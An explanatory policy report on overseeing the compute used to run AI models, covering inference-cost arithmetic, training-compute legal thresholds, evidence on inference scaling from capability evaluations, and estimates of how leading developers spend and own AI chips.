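# Governing the Compute Used to Run AI Models

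## What is inference compute, and what would it mean to govern it?

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained AI model, such as when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent writes code. Rules that use computing power to identify which AI systems need oversight mostly count training compute, the computation used to produce the model. Researchers have also proposed overseeing how much inference takes place and for whom, which is separate from regulating what a model may say.

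A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with an input. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. Later training shapes the model's behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in attempts that scored well. After that, the parameters normally stay fixed. Inference is the computation that uses them to produce a response to a request. Anyone with a copy of the parameters and suitable chips can run it.

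The usual unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a recent frontier training run at about 10^26 FLOP and a single chatbot response at about 10^14. If everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, the training run would take about 400 million years and the response three or four hours.

At these figures, a trillion responses use as much compute as one training run. ChatGPT's users were already sending about a billion messages a day in early 2025, according to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), a newsletter issue from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's use of computing power. At that rate, they would send a trillion in under three years. Training and inference also look different from outside. A training run is one long job directed by one company, while inference is a stream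 of short jobs for many customers that continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Measuring inference

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that in OpenAI's models average about three quarters of a word. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires a fresh pass through the network. Epoch AI uses a standard rule of thumb for the cost:

inference compute (FLOP) ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens produced

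The factor of 2 is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Only active parameters count because many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2×10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words, takes 10^14 FLOP. Epoch AI worked through this example to estimate the compute used by a query to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. OpenAI does not publish the model's parameter count, so Epoch AI made a deliberately high guess.

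The rule covers only the compute for generating output. The model also has to process the user's input, and in standard designs it relates each token to the ones before it, so the compute required grows faster than the length of the input. Epoch AI estimates that a typical question uses about 0.3 watt-hours of energy, a question with a 10,000-token document attached uses 2.5, and one with 100,000 tokens (about 200 pages) uses almost 40. The model doesn't have to repeat this processing for every follow-up question about the same document.

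FLOP measure an amount of work. To measure the capacity to do that work, analysts count chips, and because chips differ, they convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by dividing a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, is equivalent to about two thirds of an H100. By this measure, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that perhaps 16 million were in operation worldwide.

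Chips fall well short of their on-paper speed during inference because they spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. Epoch AI assumes, roughly, that they achieve 10% of their peak in inference, compared with 30–50% in training. On that assumption, the 500-token answer above takes about one second of one H100's time, and the same chips rented for a month can do three to five times as much computation in training as in inference. A regulator converting a cloud company's billing records into FLOP would therefore have to know, or assume, whether the customer was doing training or inference.

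For older chatbots, the length of the visible answer was a fair guide to the number of tokens produced. It is not a reliable guide for reasoning models, which also generate reasoning tokens to work through the problem before, and sometimes between, the parts of the answer that the customer sees. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, one request may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The customer cannot read the raw reasoning tokens but gets a count and pays for them at the output price. An "effort" setting, which on some models runs from "none" to "xhigh", influences how much reasoning the model does.

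OpenAI advises newcomers to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output. If the 100-billion-parameter model used all of them, the request would take 5×10^15 FLOP, fifty times as much as the ordinary answer, with the same parameters and training compute. Improving results by using more computation on each task is called inference scaling. Besides letting the model reason for longer, a developer can have it attempt a task many times and keep the best attempt.

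### The path of a request

Suppose an accountant types a question into a tax-research app. The accountant is the user and controls both the question and what happens to the answer.

The company behind the app is the application builder. Its software turns the question into one or more requests to a model, usually adding instructions and documents. The builder chooses the model and the effort setting, and can cap the number of tokens. It may also be the only company in the chain that knows who the accountant is.

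The requests go to a model host, which runs the model and sells access to its outputs. The host handles the text going in and coming out and counts the tokens. It can refuse a request, close an account, or set a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens one customer may use in a given time. But its customer is the app company, and the host may not be able to see the accountant.

The host often rents its chips from a compute provider, typically a cloud company. The provider knows how many chips the host is renting and for how long, because it bills for them, and it can cut off the supply. It has a much harder time telling what the chips are being used for. A separate company may own the chips and decide where they are located and who can rent them out, but the owner and the provider are usually the same company. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer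 Scheme for Compute Providers*, allow for a broader definition of "compute provider" that would include large technology companies using their own chips internally.

A company can hold several of these positions at once. When somebody uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI is both the application builder and the model host, but it owns hardly any of the chips. Epoch AI explains that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI's partners in 2026 were mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

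The same model can also have more than one host. Customers can use OpenAI's models through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, and Amazon's cloud business then bills them, according to OpenAI's pricing page. Epoch AI found it hard to decide whose compute such arrangements use. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on its partners' services and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the chips that ran the Microsoft-hosted versions of its models, and it recorded 20% of the revenue. Anyone writing a rule for "the company that runs the model" would face the same difficulty.

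The developer, the company that trained the model, need not be part of the chain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats this as the structural difference between overseeing inference and overseeing training, since the developer, the company serving the model and the person using it may have no connection to one another. The separation is greatest with open-weight models. A company that downloads one and runs it on rented chips is its own model host, so the only outside party is the compute provider, and there is none if the company owns the chips.

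### What existing thresholds count

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that, as of January 2025, AI-specific thresholds were based mainly on the amount of compute used in training.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text, July 2026) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, when the cumulative computation "used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds and change the threshold.

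California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the full text in AGORA's archive copy of SB 53 (2025).

US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also used 10^26 as the threshold for its reporting duties, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It required reports on very large computing clusters too, because they could host such training runs. The US government has since revoked the order. New York and Illinois have followed California with frontier-AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

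Some of the duties in these rules do concern running the model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, and the largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But a developer owes these duties because of the computation used in training, and the threshold does not change with the number of users.

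### How inference entered the discussion

The people who chose to focus on training knew how much inference there was. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for using chips as a point of oversight because they are physical, countable and made by very few manufacturers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. The paper said that most AI computation already went to inference, but the reporting duty it described for cloud companies and developers was about training.

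Their main reason was that a single copy of a model needs relatively little computing power, so nobody could reliably find every copy in use, least of all stolen ones. They added that some harms do not depend on the scale of use, since a model has to design a dangerous pathogen only once. They expected regulation of both development and deployment, and in a footnote they allowed that compute could help show who has the largest inference capacities.

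A few months earlier, Egan and Heim had proposed that compute providers check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train frontier models. They too dealt with inference compute in a footnote, writing that it was outside the paper's scope but that its oversight "might also be a future policy tool". They referred readers to an appendix in another paper, on responding to incidents with deployed models, and to a forthcoming work.

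In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. A chart in the announcement showed that the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning during training, and also when the finished model used more computation on each problem. Within months, the philosopher Toby Ord took the chart as evidence of a shift in how AI progresses. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he argued that this shift threatened the whole approach of setting thresholds on training compute.

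By 2026 a few papers had addressed the gap. Caparelli Piochi proposed reforms in *The Inference Gap*, presented at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Ansari catalogued twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI at the point of use.

### Four families of proposals

Under monitoring, compute providers or model hosts would measure large inference workloads and record or report them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes an early version, in which cloud companies would track when the inference compute used on a model passes a set threshold above its training compute. The paper acknowledges that this is more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because the cloud company has to learn something about what its customers are doing.

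Customer screening, also called know-your-customer or KYC, would have sellers establish who a buyer is, and sometimes what the buyer intends, before supplying large amounts of computing power or model access. Training has a few large customers who commit to long jobs. Ansari points out that screening for inference would instead have to handle large numbers of small requests, many generated by software.

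Usage-based thresholds would replace or supplement training compute as the trigger for legal duties. A law would apply to a model, or the company serving it, once its users, tokens, spending or inference compute passed a set amount.

Limits on serving capacity would restrict how much output anyone can produce at once, either by rationing the chips available for inference or by capping how much hosts may sell. The chips themselves already limit output. Epoch AI roughly estimates that each answer takes one second of H100 time, so a cluster of 10,000 H100s can serve about 10,000 ordinary chatbot answers a second, and far fewer if each request requires a long chain of reasoning.

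## Why move oversight from training to deployment?

Two separate arguments support overseeing how companies run models as well as how they train them. The first is that training compute is an incomplete guide to what a model can do, because using more compute to run a model can improve its answers (inference scaling). The second is that a model's total impact depends on how many copies are running. This would hold even if extra inference never improved any answer, because a million copies can do far more work in a day than one.

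### Ord's analysis

Toby Ord developed the capability argument most fully, and he also discusses the number of copies. He published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025 and a second version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), in October. Both start from reports that AI companies had gained little from expanding pre-training much beyond the scale of GPT-4. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models offered another use for the chips. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pre-training to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time on the job.

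Ord's main question is where companies will use the extra inference. They might use it at deployment, so that the model works longer on each customer's task, or during training, to produce better material for the model to learn from.

Inference at deployment moves costs from the developer to the user. A developer pays for training once, but a model that reasons a hundred times longer costs about a hundred times more to run on every task. The first AI system to do some job as well as a person might therefore cost more than the person. In the interview, Ord contrasted a system that costs a dollar an hour with an equally capable one that costs $10,000 an hour because its ability comes from inference. The expensive system would change much less at first, and researchers and policymakers could study it before it became cheap enough for wide use.

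Several of his other points follow from the same shift in costs. Stealing a model is less useful if the thief still has to pay for inference, and an open-weight model is worth less to those who download it. Richer users get better answers, and companies have less need to gather their chips in one place. A threshold on training compute may also miss a model that becomes highly capable only through inference.

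In February, Ord wrote that inference scaling could "derail" governance by training-compute thresholds. In the October version he wrote, more cautiously, that the shift "complicates" them and that the most capable models will probably still rely on large amounts of compute. He also added an exception to his point about theft. Someone who wants only a few answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons, can run a lot of inference on each, so more models become good enough for that purpose. The same trend could therefore make stolen and open-weight models less attractive to businesses but more useful to a terrorist.

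His example of inference during training is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of 2017. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used the network thousands of times to look ahead, which made its play much stronger. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the network and search had chosen together, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days the full system had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a professional, because training had moved into its parameters some of the ability that had first required heavy inference.

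Nobody outside the companies knows how well this would work for language models, and Ord wrote in October that the lack of visible success so far was a reason to doubt it. If it did work, the computation would count towards the EU's threshold because it is part of training. But the AI Act requires oversight only once a company places the model on the EU market, so a developer could greatly improve its internal models without anyone outside knowing. Ord proposes requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. This is a reason to oversee developers' internal work earlier, but not to monitor how customers use finished models.

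### How much training is inference worth?

Ord illustrates the problem for thresholds with a model trained on 10^24 FLOP. He writes that, with 10,000 times more inference, the model might perform like one trained on 10^27 FLOP, which is 1,000 times more training compute.

The October paper cites an estimate that ten times more inference improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. Since 10,000 is four factors of ten, the gain compounds four times:

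- At the low end, 3^4 = 81, so the model performs as if trained on about 8×10^25 FLOP.
- At the high end, 10^4 = 10,000, so it performs as if trained on 10^28 FLOP.

Ord's thousandfold gain falls between the two and requires each tenfold increase in inference to be worth about 5.6 times more pre-training. In February he had offered a rule of thumb that gives nearly the same result:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

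An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this works out at 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8, or about 6×10^26 FLOP. At the low end of the range, the boosted model would perform like one above the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below California's of 10^26. At the high end, it would perform like one far above both.

The estimate comes from a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which predates reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can save about one order of magnitude of compute, and their warning that techniques and domains vary too much for precise numbers. Applying such a rate four times in a row is the weakest step in the example. Ord himself notes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

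A newer paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), matched many models' public benchmark scores and token counts with estimates of their training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models trained on about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,000 tokens to reach 70%, while the best trained on about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper estimates that it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to make up for one order of magnitude less training, which is the reciprocal of Ord's 0.7. However, the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is slightly more favourable to Ord.

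Either figure supports Ord's rate across a tenfold range of training compute, but the example needs it to hold across a thousandfold range. The data are also limited. The models came from different companies at different times, most of the training figures for closed models are estimates, and the analysis leaves out running a model many times and selecting the best attempt.

The factor of 10,000 is less expensive than it sounds. Ord takes about 1,000 tokens as a typical answer from a GPT-4-level model, so 10,000 times that is 10 million tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now allows more than that in a single attempt at a hacking task. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI counts the text a model reads as well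 as the text it writes, so the comparison is loose, but an ordinary hobbyist could afford a budget on this scale.

### What the experiments found

One test developers and researchers have used for the capability argument is whether a weaker model can match a stronger one by using more tokens. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, report that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), shows that the winning model was a variant called Speciale, which the company had allowed to reason for longer. On Codeforces programming problems, Speciale used an average of 77,000 tokens and Gemini 22,000, according to the technology news site The Decoder. DeepSeek set stricter limits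 on the standard version to reduce its cost and response time.

This comparison shows that using two or three times as many tokens can sometimes close the gap between a model anyone can download and a leading closed model. It wasn't a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in much more than the length of their reasoning.

Much smaller models can gain too. Goemans and colleagues cite work on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, in which researchers had the model write many candidate solutions and then repeatedly combine groups of them into better ones. With this method, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at the high effort setting.

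A second approach is to compare a model with its predecessor, as Ord did in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* with Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the earlier Sonnet he assumed it was built on. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it used, then measured how far the older model fell below that line. The gap is the gain from the new training at an equal number of tokens, and the rest of the improvement came from longer reasoning. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the training added 6 percentage points and the longer reasoning added 28. Across three benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the new training also taught the model to make use of such long reasoning.

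The most systematic evidence comes from AISI, which varied the token budget while keeping the rest of the test the same. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so steady progress requires exponentially growing budgets.

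In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. In another test, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

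Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that using more tokens on a longer task is different from getting a better answer to the same question by thinking longer. An AI agent naturally uses more tokens on a job that takes a person a week than on one that takes an hour, because the longer job involves more steps. AISI's own data fit this description, since the tokens needed for a task grew nearly in proportion to the time a person would take. The distinction matters less for oversight than for forecasts of AI progress, because an attacker who needs 30 million tokens for a long cyberattack has to get them from somewhere either way.

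McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended AISI's tests beyond hacking. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, ten times per task, and added earlier results from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models. The models could submit an answer up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each answer was right.

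| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
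| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their token budgets were already large. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

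McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model couldn't tell which one. This overstates the benefit of inference scaling on questions whose answers are hard to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger budget was 15.5 points when the models learned whether they were right and 8.3 when they didn't. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, while someone asking for help with a biological experiment may have to wait weeks for the result. So the evidence for overseeing inference is stronger for hacking than for biology, for which these studies have nothing comparable.

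### Does training compute still set the ceiling?

If extra inference stops helping at some point, training compute still limits what a model can do, and a threshold based on it keeps much of its value. Ruiloba Portilla found such a plateau in every half-year of model releases he examined. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord predicts that inference scaling will soon begin to yield smaller gains, as he thinks pre-training already has.

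However, a regulator that measured a plateau in one generation of models couldn't assume that it would hold for the next. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the two oldest models levelled off earliest on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

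Another reason to keep watching training is that better models make better use of inference. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released on the same day, offer an unusually clean comparison. The larger one used about nine times more training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every level of effort, and on SciCode, a scientific programming test, it gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on a test of simulated customer service, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. AISI reports that two of the most capable models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded on nearly all the longest tasks in its hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens. An actor who wants the highest possible performance therefore needs both a strong model and a large inference budget.

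Developers can also train the gains from inference back into a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, argues that heavy inference costs may not last. Once a leading model can produce good reasoning, a developer can train a smaller one to imitate it (distillation). Models also learn to reach answers in fewer steps. To get about 27% of FrontierMath right, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a different collection of tests falls by a factor of 73 each year, or 27 when he weights the trends by their precision and removes an outlier.

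If a developer uses the better data from distillation to train a bigger model, training compute rises and the model crosses the legal threshold. If the developer trains a smaller model instead, it may stay below the threshold and also need little inference, so neither training compute nor inference compute would reveal its abilities. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark results may exaggerate how fast costs are falling.

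Goemans and colleagues accept that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, which makes the model itself the main point of control. But they argue that as techniques such as inference scaling improve what cheap and open models can do, more people become able to cause serious harm, even if the best performance remains with a few companies.

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly that could happen. Suppose an AI system can first do a complex programming job for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold each year, anyone could buy the same result for $500 two years later. A ceiling set by training compute offers little protection if the dangerous level of skill lies well below it, as it might for finding flaws in badly maintained software. The reply has less force where defenders use better models than attackers, because a lead at the frontier still matters there.

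### The number of copies

The argument from total impact doesn't depend on exchange rates between training and inference. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts it as a simple equation:

output ∝ I × T^c

Here I is the compute used to run a model, T is the compute used to train it, and c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that one order of magnitude of training can replace. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling I doubles the number of copies that can run, and therefore the work they do. If c is 1, doubling T as well makes each copy twice as productive, so the total work rises fourfold. A law that counts only T would treat a model the same way whether it had a thousand users or a billion.

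The equation assumes that the work of separate copies adds up. This assumption is reasonable for sending fraudulent emails or answering customers, but much less so for a single research problem, where a thousand copies might all try the same idea. Epoch AI also says that the trade-off between the two kinds of compute holds over only a few orders of magnitude. The number of copies matters little for harms that need only one success.

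With a fixed stock of chips, using more inference to make a model more capable on each task leaves fewer chips to run other copies. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could then run "millions" of copies of it. If the model's ability depends on using a hundred times more inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to soften the arrival of very capable systems. This effect may be temporary, because companies keep adding chips and getting more work from each one. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

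Ord's February essay has a formula for a model's lifetime compute that brings the two arguments together. Leaving out constant factors, it is roughly:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the pre-training data, and d is the number of questions the model answers. I now stands for the number of tokens per answer. For a GPT-4-level model, Ord uses a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With these figures, deployment uses more compute than pre-training after 10 billion questions. ChatGPT was receiving a billion messages a day in early 2025, and at that rate it would take ten days to reach 10 billion.

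If a developer doubled the reasoning its model did for every question, its total compute would rise noticeably. But someone with a single question could have the model generate trillions of tokens before the total changed much. A regulator could therefore spot mass deployment from a company's overall inference compute, but it would need figures for individual customers to find one using an extraordinary amount of compute on one dangerous task.

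## How much AI compute goes to inference, and who runs it?

To monitor inference, a regulator would need to know how much there is and which companies run it. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate their compute (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Most of the available figures are in dollars and come from press reports, executives' testimony and the documents companies file before going public.

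### What the leading companies spend

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. About $5 billion went to research and development (R&D), leaving roughly $2 billion for inference. In 2025 OpenAI spent $16.3 billion, split about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. It derived the inference figure from Anthropic's revenue of about $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%, which imply that serving customers cost the other 60% of revenue. This method counts everything Anthropic spent on delivering its product as inference. The figure also depends on the margin. It would be $2.25 billion at a margin of 50% and $3.15 billion at 30%.

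Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before listing its shares, provided firmer numbers in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion. Most of that went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

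| Company and period | Compute spending | R&D | Inference for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $5 billion | about $2 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | most | less than a third |

Inference's share of spending grew at OpenAI and apparently shrank at Anthropic, though the two Anthropic figures come from different methods, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but most of its compute still went to R&D. A company that earns more from customers can also rent more chips for research, so inference's share doesn't have to rise with the number of users.

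The other 2026 figures do not separate inference from other uses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute during the year. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. The chief financial officer of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that the share would be similar in 2026. That half includes inference for business customers using Gemini models, but it also includes chips that Google rents to companies such as Anthropic, which may use them for training or inference.

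### Research also uses inference

The R&D spending in these figures covers much more than training the models that developers release. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released. By that estimate, final runs, which are usually what people mean when they discuss training-compute thresholds, took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending that year. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 23% and 12% of it, respectively.

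Some of the remaining R&D compute is also used for inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish how they use their compute, perhaps every two weeks. Its "internal inference" category covers safety and capability tests, the coding agents that a company's own staff use, and the attempts at tasks that a model makes during reinforcement learning. The chips run inference to produce those attempts, although California's SB 53 counts them towards training compute.

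"Inference compute" can thus mean the compute that serves customers or the larger amount that runs models for any purpose. Outsiders can't easily tell how much larger it is. Anthropic has called for companies to report their compute allocation and gave a snapshot of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure is not a total for internal inference, but it suggests that a regulator who looked only at sales to customers would miss a substantial use of the most advanced models.

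A split in dollars also doesn't give a split in FLOP, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in inference than in a well-run training job. Research experiments are inefficient too, since jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. OpenAI's even split in 2025 is best read as an even split of chip time.

### Why the world total is harder to split

Even the number of chips in operation is uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but data centres take time to install them. About 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

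It is even less certain what they were running. Epoch AI thinks that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half, and it doesn't attempt a full breakdown of the rest. Its likely candidates include smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, image and audio generators, biology, robotics and recommender systems. Recommender systems choose the posts and advertisements shown on sites such as Instagram, and they may use about half of Meta's AI compute. A worldwide figure for "AI inference" therefore depends heavily on whether it includes them, though few people who worry about AI agents are thinking of recommender systems.

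The common claim that inference takes about 80% of AI compute can't be checked without a date, a definition of inference and a unit (dollars, energy, chip time or FLOP). The available estimates do allow a rough test. The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If half of that went to R&D, as at OpenAI, then R&D at these five companies took 19% of the world's operating AI compute. Inference could then have taken at most 81%, and only if all the remaining compute went to inference.

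So 80% is close to the upper limit for that date, and the real share was probably well below it, because many other companies train models. The limit would be higher if the count included inference within R&D. This is consistent with the 2024 statement by Sastry, Heim and colleagues that most AI computation already went to inference. "Most" could mean 55% or 75%, and the public data don't show which.

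### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter and Meta a little over a tenth. The data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon but do not include every owner. If most of the missing chips belong to smaller companies, the five companies' true share is lower.

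A regulator could apply a rule about the chips themselves, such as a duty to report their location, to most of the stock by dealing with five American companies. The other 29% would be about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, nearly as many as the five leading developers used.

Some of that remainder is used by the same large companies. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, earned 45% of its revenue in early 2026 from one customer and 20% from another. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft, itself one of the biggest owners of AI chips, and OpenAI. The AI developer xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, has started renting out some of the chips it previously used itself. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a change of user that a register of chip owners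 would not have shown.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's estimates of use count all the compute that a developer employs for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. For the end of 2025 they are, in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
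| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its known data centres |

The medians add up to 6.1 million. The low ends add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, or 27% to 55% of the 16 million in operation, but the five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

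OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable. The company disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity, which Epoch AI converted into 1.74 million chips using the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling and the power each type draws. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending and rental prices at the time gave a similar result, 1.64 million.

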